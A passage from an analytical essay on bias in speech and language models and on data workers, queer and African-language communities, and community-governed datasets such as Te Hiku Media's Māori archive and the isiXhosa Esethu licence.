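The cause is unknown. It may be a shortage of recordings, but neither company has disclosed the gender of the speakers in its training data. A shortage may not fully explain the gaps, because women are scarcer than men in many speech datasets, yet both models recognised women better on average in two of the study's three datasets. Differences in pitch, loudness and speaking speed did not explain the gaps. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), every system made more errors for male speakers than for female ones, though the difference was not always significant.

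According to *Lost in Transcription* (2026), mistakes in automatic subtitles lower people's opinion of both the speaker and the content. If a speech recogniser makes more mistakes for nonbinary speakers, audiences may think less of those speakers because of the software's errors.

### Pronouns, husbands and medical appointments

Language models have become much better at using the pronouns people ask for. In a standard test, the model reads that someone's pronouns are, say, "xe/xem/xyr" and then fills in a blank in a sentence about that person. Early models chose the right form of such *neopronouns*, or newly coined pronouns, only 7.6 percent of the time. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025, GPT-4o scored between 95 and 99 percent on eight sets of neopronouns. Claude 4 Sonnet, which did better with "xe" than with "he", scored between 93 and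 100 percent.

DeepSeek-V3 scored much lower, with results as low as 1 percent, but it also got "he" right only 21 percent of the time and "she" 16 percent. When given a few worked examples, it scored at least 73 percent for every pronoun. This suggests that its low scores came mostly from misinterpreting the task rather than from bias against nonbinary people.

Some misgendering has a technical cause that developers could fix without new data. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) tested two diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a passage out of order. When the researchers filled in one correct pronoun early, one model's misgendering of people who use "xe" fell by 37 percentage points, with no change to the training data.

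Models handle gender worse when a text doesn't state it. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) at Apple tested this with 640 short texts by writers in Ireland, India and the United States. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each text as journalism or as comedy. The models rarely changed an explicit "he" or "she", but they often added "he" or "she" where the original had "they" or no pronoun. They tended to use "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors.

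Some of the rewrites also made people heterosexual. In one text, Eli Thompson had cooked dinner for "the husband", which GPT-4o changed to "her husband". In another, the writer was about to marry a woman called Kelsey, and Gemini's version had Kelsey making "an honest man" of them. These cases and several other kinds of unplanned error together made up 2.2 percent of the data.

The model's use of "her" for someone with a husband is better evidence of a heteronormative assumption than most bias scores provide. The usual rival explanation is base rates, since most people with husbands are women. Base rates explain why the model chose "her", but not why it added a gender when the original text worked without one. The result doesn't show where this tendency came from, and a model could learn it from ordinary news stories, which nearly always give people a gender.

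Base rates are a stronger alternative explanation in medicine. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to give a single appointment to either a cisgender or a transgender patient. The prompts gave only the patients' names, ages, sex at birth and gender identity. The OpenAI and Google models favoured transgender patients for HIV tests and mental health care, while most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology. When asked directly, all seven responded that both patients deserved equal treatment.

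A model with no medical information may be choosing the patient who is more likely to need the service. Hirsch and colleagues reply that how common a need is in a group doesn't determine which of two patients should go first. When they gave both patients equally urgent symptoms, the bias shrank but did not disappear. This suggests that the bias would be smaller in a real clinic, where the symptoms are usually known. Some of the models' explanations were also medically wrong. For example, Llama 3 passed over a transgender patient for an ultrasound, with an explanation that assumed gender-affirming care had removed the need for one.

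Simpler tests compare the probability a model assigns to a stereotype about a queer identity with the probability it assigns to the same sentence about another identity. Results vary widely between models. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026), where 50 percent means no bias, scores for bias against transgender people ran from 11.8 percent for GPT-2 to 96.2 percent for a small version of the multilingual model BLOOM. Both models are old. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), a Dutch version of the test, warns that such scores may partly reflect how often each identity word appears in the training data, so a low score does not prove that a model is fair.

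### Is the gap for African languages closing?

The gap between models' scores in English and in African languages is closing, though unevenly. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares models' scores in English with their average in 14 African languages, over seven tasks such as reading comprehension, mathematics and translation. Google's Gemma 2 scored 80.6 in English and 43.5 in the African languages. Gemma 3, its successor of the same size, scored 79.5 and 52.6, which cut the gap from 37 points to 27. But Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 at translating into African languages. GPT-4.1 had the highest average in the African languages, at 67.0, compared with 81.0 in English. These models are all at least a year old, so newer models may have narrowed the gap further.

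*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge written by more than 350 researchers in over 65 countries, shows that high average scores can hide large gaps between languages. Some models averaged over 90 percent across languages. But on a set of questions translated into 131 language varieties, even the best commercial model scored 68 percentage points lower in its worst language than in its best. The best downloadable model averaged over 25 points lower in sub-Saharan African languages than in European or East Asian ones.

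A shortage of data explains much of this. Across the 14 African languages, the amount of text in a large web dataset had a rank correlation of 0.85 with GPT-4o's relative accuracy at identifying topics and 0.64 with its relative translation quality. Fourteen languages are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern is plausible. Decolonial critics can still ask why so little text exists. Colonial governments often ran schools and offices in English or French, which probably reduced how much people later wrote in Yoruba or Wolof. These tests cannot separate the effects of that history from those of poverty or poor internet access.

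Developers' choices also affect how much people pay to use a model in their own language. Companies usually charge by the token, and *The African Language Tax* (2026) measures how many more tokens a text needs in an African language than in English. Yoruba needed 2.55 times as many tokens as English with an older OpenAI system and 1.85 times as many with a newer one. French needs 1.18 times as many.

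Amharic, an Ethiopian language with its own script, needs 7.4 times as many tokens as English in the newer OpenAI system. The script is a more likely explanation than colonial rule, since Italy occupied Ethiopia for only about five years. But a gap this large is avoidable, because Google's Gemma 4 needs only 2.5 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English. For Yoruba, BLOOM has the lowest ratio in the comparison, at 1.36. An international group of volunteer researchers released BLOOM in 2022 after deliberately including African languages in its training data.

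## What data workers, artists and communities say

The volunteers who made sure BLOOM was trained on Yoruba text presumably thought Yoruba speakers would want this. Testing a model cannot confirm that, so researchers and journalists have to ask people whether they want to be in AI training data, and what it is like to work on that data. The answers vary a lot, partly because some people are much easier to reach than others.

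### Pay and trauma in Nairobi

The best-known testimony comes from Kenya. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had hired Sama to label text about sexual abuse, suicide and torture, to train a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. The labellers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered other costs, such as supervisors, and that labellers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax.

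Four of the labellers spoke to Perrigo anonymously, and all described mental scars from the work. Perrigo also saw payslips and internal documents, which make the pay figures hard to dispute, although they concern one project that ended in early 2022. Four interviews are too few to show how common the psychological harm was.

Better evidence of harm came from the lawsuit that about 185 former Facebook moderators brought against Meta. In December 2024 news organisations reported that a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital had assessed 144 of them and found severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 81 percent. Even if none of the others had it, the rate among all the claimants would be about 63 percent. People who sue are probably worse off than colleagues who don't, so the rate among all moderators may be lower.

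In Nairobi in early 2026, Koebler interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who had spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame. He then worked a second job as the human behind AI sex chatbots, exchanging messages with lonely people he suspected were in the United States. An algorithm assigned his persona, and he posed as a woman or a gay person when the conversation required it. He developed insomnia and PTSD, and eventually quit.

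He is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay, mental health services and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Koebler writes that data labellers often earn just a few dollars a day. This suggests that pay has not improved much since Perrigo's report, but we can't infer a trend from the two figures because they cover different jobs.

Low pay is common elsewhere too. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) cites 2025 ratings by Fairwork, a research project that scores employers. Of 16 online platforms that hire people for short tasks such as data labelling, only four met its standard of paying at least the local minimum wage. Fairwork gives credit only where it finds evidence, so some of the other twelve may also pay the minimum wage.

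### Lawsuits, organising and a vanishing employer

Since the union vote in Nairobi in May 2023, workers have found it easier to organise than to keep an employer to bargain with. According to Capital FM, when Sama announced its Nairobi redundancies in April 2026, it said it had tried and failed to keep Meta's work. On 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was closing down and selling its assets.

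Sama has an obvious reason to blame the people who sued it, but losing Meta's contract probably hurt it at least as much as the lawsuits did. Former employees who win damages may find little left to collect from Sama, so their claims against Meta matter more. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, describes the dispute as a question of who is accountable for the harm.

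Several groups of former workers are pursuing claims over their working conditions, and their members may overlap. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million. One of them, code-named MAE, accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and the dismissal of anyone who did not comply. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for what they call exploitative conditions.

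In September 2026 the French union CGT and two Kenyan civil society organisations served a formal notice on the French company Teleperformance, accusing its Kenyan subsidiary of violating its employees' fundamental rights, according to allAfrica's *Une multinationale française mise en accusation par plusieurs associations* (2026). Teleperformance now owns Majorel, whose Nairobi staff moderated content for TikTok. The Cairo Review's *AI’s Dark Secrets* (2026) argues more broadly that multinationals should protect data workers and answer for their wellbeing wherever they are.

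Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a court in Kenya also gave outsourced workers the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplaces. The ruling could matter a great deal to workers whose firm stays open.

Some workers draw the colonial comparison themselves. At a labour association's recruitment event in Nairobi in February 2026, a speaker called Angela compared labellers' position with life under the Imperial British East Africa Company, which ran much of what is now Kenya until 1895. "We are just products, part of their operation," she said. She called Apple and Meta the British imperialist companies of today. The parallel is loose, since Meta has never governed Kenya, but her remarks are evidence that the decolonial critique appeals to people outside universities. They are weaker evidence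 of what most labellers think, because people who attend such an event are likely to be angrier than those who stay at home.

Much of the testimony also comes from a few organisers. Michael Geoffrey Asia and Mathenge, the co-founder of the 2023 union, both published their accounts through the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. Insiders can notice things a visiting researcher would miss. But Koebler's driver in Nairobi was also a data labeller, and many others like her have probably never joined an association or written a testimony.

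### Ten times the usual pay

Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds datasets to counter online abuse, has tried to treat data workers as experts. Chandhiramowuli worked alongside its staff, mostly online, from April to December 2024 for a study that also draws on 12 interviews with staff and contributors. The study examines whether data work can be *reparative*, meaning that it helps right an injustice.

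For one Tattle project, 23 people wrote prompts in Hindi to test how safely language models handle hate and sex-related crimes. They included social workers, journalists and psychologists, and many belonged to marginalised communities or worked closely with them. Tattle paid them 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate for data work in India. It limited sessions to 90 minutes a week and offered counselling. At the end, it divided the unspent pay budget among them, which raised the rate to about $20 an hour.

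This did not make the dataset very expensive. If all 23 contributors had attended all six workshops, their pay would have come to about $4,200, or roughly two dollars for each of the 2,000 prompts. This estimate excludes staff and counselling. Tattle learned that its funder, the industry consortium ML Commons, thought the bid expensive even for a pilot. A founder of another data work firm told the researchers that new companies win contracts by quoting very low prices.

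Contributors also influenced what the datasets measured, which labellers who can only choose from a fixed list cannot do. In a separate project, they helped build a list of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. They pointed out that some sexual slurs also demean sex work as a profession, and suggested adding "profession" to the categories.

Most of the contributors were happy with their pay. An assistant professor said it was "like a gift or a prize", but acknowledged that people with less money might see it differently. A consultant who had previously worked with Tattle refused to join the Hindi project because the pay was too low. People who leave over money are harder to interview than those who stay, so the study may overstate satisfaction.

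Contributors' views on control are more awkward for advocates of community ownership. Tattle wanted contributors to help decide who could use the datasets and on what terms, but most considered this Tattle's job. Some had more urgent worries. According to Tattle's research lead, several journalists had faced physical violence, and one asked why online abuse was a problem worth solving.

Most contributors leaned towards letting platforms such as Instagram and YouTube use the data, even for free, if that might protect women and queer people. One called this unfair but said that unfairness was "the reality that we've always lived in". Only one contributor pressed for more independence and questioned the licence.

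Chandhiramowuli and colleagues conclude that including harmed people in a dataset does not repair the harm unless those people can hold the companies to account. They may be right, since people who see no prospect of doing that with Instagram have little reason to spend an evening discussing licences. But this is the researchers' conclusion, while most contributors wanted less abuse online and were willing to accept poor terms to get it.

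### Fifteen queer artists

The artist Keith Haring left one of his last works, "Unfinished Painting", incomplete to represent how AIDS cuts lives short. In late 2023 someone posted a version that generative AI had completed, and many people were furious. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) opens with this story and reports on interviews with 15 queer artists in the United States.

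The team recruited the artists through a web form posted on Reddit and Twitter, where they asked for people with "positive or negative" attitudes to generative AI. They interviewed each artist for about an hour between March and May 2024. Nine of the 15 disliked generative AI, four were neutral and two liked it. Eight of the 15 had never used it.

The artists' main objection was that developers had taken art without asking. One feared that Microsoft might be using pictures from a Tumblr blog they had not thought about since 2013. This artist did not trust companies to respect an opt-out, so they now share art only in person. Another compared scraping with tracing, which fan artists condemn unless the original artist has offered the drawing as a template.

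Asking permission would not satisfy everyone. One fan artist said it would make generative AI "a lot more ethical", but she worried that a model might use artists' work to produce images that insult other people. Many also worried about jobs, although only one of the 15 made a living mainly from art. A few blamed capitalism more than the technology, and one wished that artists would campaign for workers' rights instead of debating whether anyone should use AI.

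Almost any artist could make these complaints, and Taylor and colleagues accept that such refusals are not unique to queer people. They base their case for a queer element on what the artists valued about making things. One man crochets presents for his friends and considers this queer because American men do not learn to show affection that way. He values a thing partly for who made it, which may be why a picture generated from a prompt does not appeal to him.

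An artist who refuses to share work online and shows it only in person reaches far fewer people. Online communities were also an important part of the artistic lives of many of the 15, and one had discovered through fan fiction that she was queer. Suspicion of AI has made these communities less pleasant. Artists now face false accusations of using it, and some film themselves drawing to prove that they didn't.

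The two who liked generative AI were a musical theatre artist, who used it more than anyone else in the group, and a comics artist, who rarely used it. The musical theatre artist still thought people should say when AI had done part of the work. Others found limited uses for it. A science fiction writer who disliked AI used it to edit pitch letters but said she would never use it for her stories.

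Several artists preferred early image generators because the results were strange and did not compete with human work. One was excited by *data poisoning*, in which artists alter their pictures to spoil them as training data. He hoped it would make the models' output less predictable.

The interviews are good evidence of why some queer artists refuse to be in training data, but weak evidence of how many do. If artists who disliked generative AI were four times as likely to fill in the form as those who liked it, the two groups would be almost equally common among the artists who saw the form. Most of the 15 participants were white, and those who gave their age were between 20 and 33. When the team noticed how negative the volunteers were, it focused on explaining why, so the paper contains less about the attractions of AI. The interviews also took place more than two years ago, and image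 generators have improved a lot since.

Following Muñoz, Taylor and colleagues treat queer art as partly a refusal of capitalism, and say that AI images shared by OpenAI's Sam Altman do not become queer art just because he is gay. Defining queer art this way makes it too easy to conclude that it conflicts with a commercial product. Fortunately, they did not use this definition in their recruitment form, which accepted anyone who identified as a queer artist.

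### Are marginalised Americans more hostile to AI?

A larger survey suggests the artists' hostility is not just due to who uses Reddit. Oliver Haimson and three colleagues at the University of Michigan surveyed 742 people in the United States. Non-binary and transgender people had the most negative views of AI, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025). Women were less positive than men. Disabled people, especially those who were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions, were more negative than non-disabled people.

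About 1 percent of American adults are transgender, so a random sample of 742 would contain only seven or eight. The team therefore recruited extra people from minority groups. The idea for the survey came from an earlier project on augmented reality, in which transgender participants kept raising doubts about AI. "We didn't even ask them about AI," Haimson told The Advocate. This makes it less likely that leading questions produced the scepticism.

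Age does not explain the result either. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a paper on American attitudes, cites research in which younger people were more likely to trust AI. Transgender Americans are younger than average, so based on age alone, we would expect them to view AI more favourably.

Haimson attributes people's distrust of AI to the harm it has done them, for example when facial recognition misgenders them. This is plausible for transgender people, but it doesn't fit well with his finding that Black participants were more positive about AI than white participants, since facial recognition and predictive policing have harmed Black Americans too.

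Race has predicted attitudes toward AI inconsistently in other research. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* also describes a 2023 survey in which Black respondents were less likely to choose an AI system over a human provider. The two surveys need not conflict, because people can be optimistic about AI in general and still want a human to treat them. But critics should not assume that every group harmed by AI will oppose it.

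People may also use a technology they dislike because they have nothing better. In August and September 2026, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on mental health, relationships, and gender or sexual health (*I had nobody to turn to*, 2026). Some LGBTQ+ respondents thought chatbots might be less biased against them than the people they knew offline. Others avoided chatbots because they worried about privacy or flattery.

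Across 15 situations, LGBTQ+ respondents were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely than others to have used a chatbot. The comparison group had only 13 people, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 18.6 points. Hobbs and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to do short online tasks, so their respondents were probably more comfortable with technology than most people. More than a third lived in the United States and the rest in 16 other countries, which makes it hard to say whom the results represent.

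### Missing Indigenous relatives

In parts of the United States, Indigenous women are murdered at more than ten times the national average rate. In *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here*, Gupta, Stephenson and colleagues (2026) studied how Indigenous communities in North America use technology to search for missing relatives. The researchers decided against interviews because outside institutions had often made families relive traumatic events and then misrepresented what they said.

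Instead, between December 2024 and February 2025, the team ran thousands of Google searches and collected the addresses of 123,029 web pages. Language models on the university's own computers helped pick out relevant pages, and researchers read 140 of them closely. These pages described families and advocates using social media, news sites and emergency alerts to organise searches and publicise cases that the police had neglected.

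The relatives' problem is often that official data doesn't exist. The Urban Indian Health Institute, an Indigenous health organisation, counted 5,712 cases of missing or murdered Indigenous people in the United States, of which only 116 appeared in federal databases. The queer artist who took their own pictures offline wanted to disappear from other people's data, while these families want officials to record their relatives properly. Both want more control over what others do with information about them, but a rule that only let people opt out would not help the families.

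Gupta and colleagues took more care than most collectors of web data. They sought advice from a state task force and Indigenous organisations, and did not analyse missing-person posters or pages in Indigenous languages. Non-Native researchers did the initial coding, and Native colleagues guided and reviewed it. But about a third of the 140 pages came from news sites and 17 came from law enforcement, so journalists and police officers had chosen many of the words the researchers studied.

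The team also plans to publish a dataset of the pages, partly because families and advocates have already made the stories public. LAION's defenders could make a similar argument about photographs. But a mother who talks to a newspaper in the hope of finding her daughter has not necessarily agreed to appear in a research dataset. Consulting advocacy organisations makes this collection much easier to defend than LAION's, but those organisations cannot consent for every family.

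### Optimism in poorer countries

Large surveys support Arora's claim that people in poorer countries tend to be more hopeful about AI than people in rich ones. In 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 percent agreed and in Indonesia 80 percent, compared with 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands. Ipsos warns that its online samples in countries such as Indonesia are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population.

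The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries avoided much of this problem by interviewing people face to face in many poorer countries. It found a less clear pattern. About half of adults in the United States, Italy and Australia were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, but so were about half of Brazilians. Only 12 percent of Kenyans and 14 percent of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half of Americans. Many Kenyans' opinions of AI are therefore first impressions that could easily change.

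None of this refutes what the Kenyan labellers say. A Nairobi moderator knows far more than the average Kenyan about what the work pays and what it does to people, so her testimony should count for more on those subjects, but not on whether Kenyan hospitals ought to use AI, where patients have at least as much at stake. Critics sometimes move from the first kind of question to the second without noticing that they need to ask different people.

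### Queer workers who cannot speak openly

In December 2025, 16 queer attendees at EurIPS, a machine learning conference in Copenhagen, spent 90 minutes looking for harms in four imaginary AI systems. Each group of four took one case: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a chatbot that shows adverts, a filter for sexually explicit images, or a team of workers labelling hateful text. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

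The groups used a scheme that researchers originally designed for online risks to children. It sorts harms into *content* (such as a chatbot's answers), *conduct* (behaviour a system encourages), *contact* (relationships it creates or cuts off) and *contract* (the terms people have to accept). For example, one group worried that a chatbot might use what people disclosed about their sexuality to show them adverts for conversion therapy.

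All four groups traced harms to early decisions about what a system was for and what data it would use. The organisers acknowledge that their worksheet may have caused this agreement, since it included questions such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?" The groups had only 30 minutes for the analysis, and nobody ran an ordinary technical audit for comparison. The results are more useful for deciding what to investigate than as evidence that any real product is harmful. Participants also recognised that a chatbot might do more good than harm for a queer person with no safe access to a therapist, which fits what some of Hobbs and colleagues' respondents said.

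Queer data workers who label hate speech may spend the working day reading abuse of people like themselves, and non-disclosure agreements may stop them from talking about it. In countries that criminalise gay sex, such as Kenya, they may be unable to explain their distress or organise as queer workers without risking prosecution.

But the workshop's participants had backgrounds in AI research and policy, and none had worked professionally on the kinds of system they examined, so their accounts are not testimony from such workers. Their information about Kenyan pay came from Perrigo's 2023 article, so it does not independently confirm his figures. Queer labellers in Nairobi could say much more about the problem, but speaking about it at a union meeting may be dangerous for them. An anonymous survey might reach some of them, if neither their employer nor the police could identify the respondents.

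## Datasets governed by the communities they come from

An anonymous survey could show what queer data workers want, but companies would still control the data. Some communities have built datasets that they govern themselves. The best-known example belongs to a Māori radio station.

### A radio archive in the far north of New Zealand

Five *iwi*, or tribes, collectively own Te Hiku Media, a charity in the town of Kaitāia, according to the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ. It has archived its broadcasts since 1990, including interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori at home. Its staff set out to build software that could transcribe the archive to make it easier to use.

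They first needed recordings matched with the exact words spoken. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, about 300 hours of speech in total, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. That is only about seven minutes per person, but few outside companies could have persuaded so many Māori speakers to help so quickly.

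Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), who work at Te Hiku, report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that its training data later grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and that the share of words its software got wrong fell from 27 to 10 percent. The team also switched to a newer type of model, so the extra data was not the only cause.

Their paper describes a version of the model that Te Hiku held back. Native speakers in the region often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like *hakarongo*. Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly. The new one made fewer errors overall, but it sometimes turned *whakamua*, "forward", into *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The team suspected that training on 930 extra hours of English had led the model to write "h" for every "h" sound.

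Te Hiku's language specialists refused to release a model that failed on their own region's speech. The team added about 90 hours of recordings with more regional variation and over 500 hours of synthetic data that mixed Māori and English. The added data fixed the problem and reduced the overall error rate further. A company that looked only at the overall error rate would probably have released the faulty version, so this is a good example of community control changing a product.

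Te Hiku has also built Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation, and Whare Kōrero, a platform where tribal radio stations can upload their programmes (Kukutai, 2024).

### What the guardianship licence permits

Te Hiku shares its data and tools under a *kaitiakitanga* licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship. According to Spano and Zhang (2025), in *Indigenous data sovereignty in intangible cultural heritage governance*, the two main requirements are that any project using the data must directly benefit Māori people and that anything made from the data falls under the same licence. Te Hiku Media rejects simple open access. In the terms for its programming interface, it says that colonisation has held back Māori innovation, and that by opening everything "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

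Te Hiku Media's licence terms vary by product. People who upload recordings to Kaituhi, the transcription service, remain the guardians of those recordings, but Te Hiku Media forbids them to use the service to build Māori datasets or language models. With Rongo, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of users' recordings and may use them to improve its own models. It calls the licence a "living license" and expects to change it.

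Many technology companies also learn from their users' data and reserve the right to change their terms. Te Hiku differs mainly in that it answers to five iwi and limits itself to purposes that support the Māori language. A Māori user from another part of the country may trust Te Hiku more than Google, but does not necessarily have more say over what it does.

Around 2018 the American translation company Lionbridge offered Māori academics and radio groups 45 US dollars an hour for recordings. Te Hiku refused because it expected the company to put profit ahead of reviving the language and then sell the resulting products back to Māori. If the offer was for each hour of audio, 300 hours would have earned Te Hiku only 13,500 US dollars. Building an alternative required far more money. The New Zealand government invested 13 million New Zealand dollars in Te Hiku's language platform, according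 to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*.

Some Māori disagree with Te Hiku's description of the offer as colonisation. Karaitiana Taiuru, who has drafted Māori data licences, argues that Māori are "perhaps the biggest culprit" in commercialising their own language. He points to an online dictionary that charges its users, and to people who created Māori terms for Android phones and did not share them. He complains that nobody objects to such practices until they threaten a Māori-owned business. This is a fair challenge to any guardian, since a licence that excludes Lionbridge can also exclude a Māori teacher who wants to build something without asking permission.

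### Enforcing a licence after someone has copied the data

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 hours of Hawaiian. Te Hiku's staff replied in a blog post, *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Willison (2023) quotes their main questions in *8th February 2023*: where the Indigenous data came from, who gave OpenAI access to it, and who gave the company the right to make something from it and release the result to everyone.

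OpenAI did not name its sources, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the recordings included Te Hiku's programmes or whether any of the speakers had agreed.

A public discussion on Hugging Face shows how little a community can do once a model has been trained on its data. In mmitchell's *Māori language governance & removal*, a user proposes working with Māori on how their data may be used, and retraining OpenAI's Whisper without it. Sanchit Gandhi replies that only OpenAI could retrain the model, because only OpenAI has the training data. He suggests a setting that would stop Whisper from choosing Māori as its output language. But this would affect only the copies whose owners used the setting, and the model would still contain whatever it had learned from the recordings. Another user, mahelona, then explains that they are not asking for the data, but want to know what it was and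 how OpenAI got it.

The objection that licences are hard to enforce is largely correct. A licence works on people who ask for the data or at least read the terms, but it does little against a developer who scrapes the same speech from a website, particularly one who doesn't disclose what they took. Even Kaituhi's ban on building language models is hard to police. A company could upload its own Māori recordings and train a model on the transcripts, and to Te Hiku it would look like any other high-volume customer.

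Te Hiku can better protect its recordings by keeping control of them. Developers can send audio to Te Hiku's model and get a transcript back without receiving the model's training data. Te Hiku can also cut off a customer it catches breaking the rules. Neither measure protects recordings that are already public, and as a broadcaster, Te Hiku has to make many of its recordings public.

### Ten hours of isiXhosa

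A licence can also be designed to make outsiders pay. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) created one for African languages and tried it on isiXhosa, the first language of about 8 million South Africans. Their team came mainly from Lelapa AI, a South African company, and Way With Words, a transcription firm. Eight speakers recorded 10 hours of themselves reading articles from a government magazine. Only about 61 hours of isiXhosa speech were publicly available before then.

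Under the Esethu licence, anyone may use the recordings for research. African companies may also use them commercially for free, but other companies must pay, and the money must fund more recordings in isiXhosa or another African language.

The team had trouble deciding which companies count as African. They settled on companies headquartered in an African country and those elsewhere whose largest shareholding is African. A start-up headquartered in Nairobi would therefore pay nothing even if American investors owned nearly all of it.

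The recordings improved Meta's multilingual speech recogniser, which got 35.6 percent of the words in the isiXhosa test wrong before further training on the new data and 31.0 percent wrong afterwards. But the test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people, so it is weak evidence of how well the software works for other isiXhosa speakers. The improvement also depended on Meta having already trained the model on over a thousand languages, without which ten hours of speech would have been much less useful.

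The financial plan is less convincing. Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year. They assume monthly fees start at 1 percent of the cost of the original dataset and grow by 20 percent each quarter. If new recordings cost as much per hour as the first ten, the first month's fees would pay for six minutes of speech, and the full year's fees for just over an hour and a half. The projection must rely on much lower costs or much higher income, and the paper reports no sales.

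Rajab and colleagues say that the language community keeps ownership, but the published terms give isiXhosa speakers no vote. Commercial users apply to the project's data partner, and the two parties to the commercial agreement can decide to spend the proceeds on a different African language. The speakers received what the paper calls a fair rate, and future speakers might get paid work. This arrangement is better than scraping, but it resembles an ethical business more than community government.

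A licence like this can still determine whether data is shared. An earlier project collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, but did not release them because it had no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who made them.

### Fourteen gender-expansive speakers

The main danger for queer speakers is that someone will use recordings of their voices to identify other queer people. The Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech corpus (MAGES) contains recordings of 14 people who do not identify as simply male or female. University researchers let them describe their gender in their own words. Anyone who wants the recordings must first meet the lead researcher and explain how they plan to use them. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* reports that researchers have used the recordings to model gender-diverse synthetic voices.

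A meeting lets the researcher who controls access ask questions that no standard form includes, and refuse applicants whose answers are evasive. It would probably deter anyone building a detector of queer voices. But it cannot control what an approved applicant does later, and it would not work for thousands of applicants. It also leaves the decision to one researcher rather than the 14 speakers, who may disagree about which uses are acceptable. If that researcher retires or changes jobs, someone else has to take over or the recordings may become unavailable.

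MAGES also has only 14 speakers, so the margin of error could easily exceed 5 percentage points, and a test on MAGES might miss a real gap.

By contrast, anyone can download the recordings in another collection, A Palette of Transmasculine Voices. Its 20 speakers include transgender, nonbinary and cisgender people. Its terms limit the recordings to clinical purposes, such as helping transmasculine people who want voice coaching, and do not allow AI training. Open access suits that purpose because a speech therapist anywhere can use the recordings, but the limit depends on users' honesty.

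Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation*, published a framework in September for making such choices with the community. It has four phases, which can overlap and repeat:

- *Community*: the organisers decide whom the project is for, and say openly who is missing.
- *Project formulation*: members decide what kind of speech to record, whether to publish it, how to store it and how people can withdraw.
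- *Modes of participation*: members choose whether to record, label or organise, and how they want to be paid or credited.
- *Personal autonomy*: each person decides how others may use their own contribution, and the group settles which decisions need a consensus.

Recorded conversations about queer life would test speech software better than recordings of listed commands, but they could include intimate stories that speakers later want removed. Speakers may also want to update their gender in the dataset or withdraw recordings made before their voices changed.

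The framework does not assume that queer people want secrecy. Sheppard and colleagues describe StammerTalk, a project in which people who stutter helped create a speech dataset and then argued for its public release. Many participants found the work empowering. Some queer speakers might also find it empowering to be publicly identifiable.

So far the framework is a list of good questions, and the paper does not report a dataset made with it. The framework also has no rule for the hardest decision, which is what to do when speakers disagree about publishing. If 12 want to publish and two do not, the group could leave out the two speakers' recordings or keep the whole dataset private. Like the earlier audit by the same four researchers, the framework comes partly from Meta's research laboratory. Some queer speakers would probably want to know what Meta hopes to do with their voices before joining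 a project that uses it.

### Depending on large companies

Communities that control their data may still rely on large companies for almost everything else. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026) reviews projects for Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut, including government programmes and partnerships with large technology companies. It finds that some practices empower communities while others reproduce colonial dynamics. It argues that these projects can be ethical and revive languages only if communities have real control over the data.

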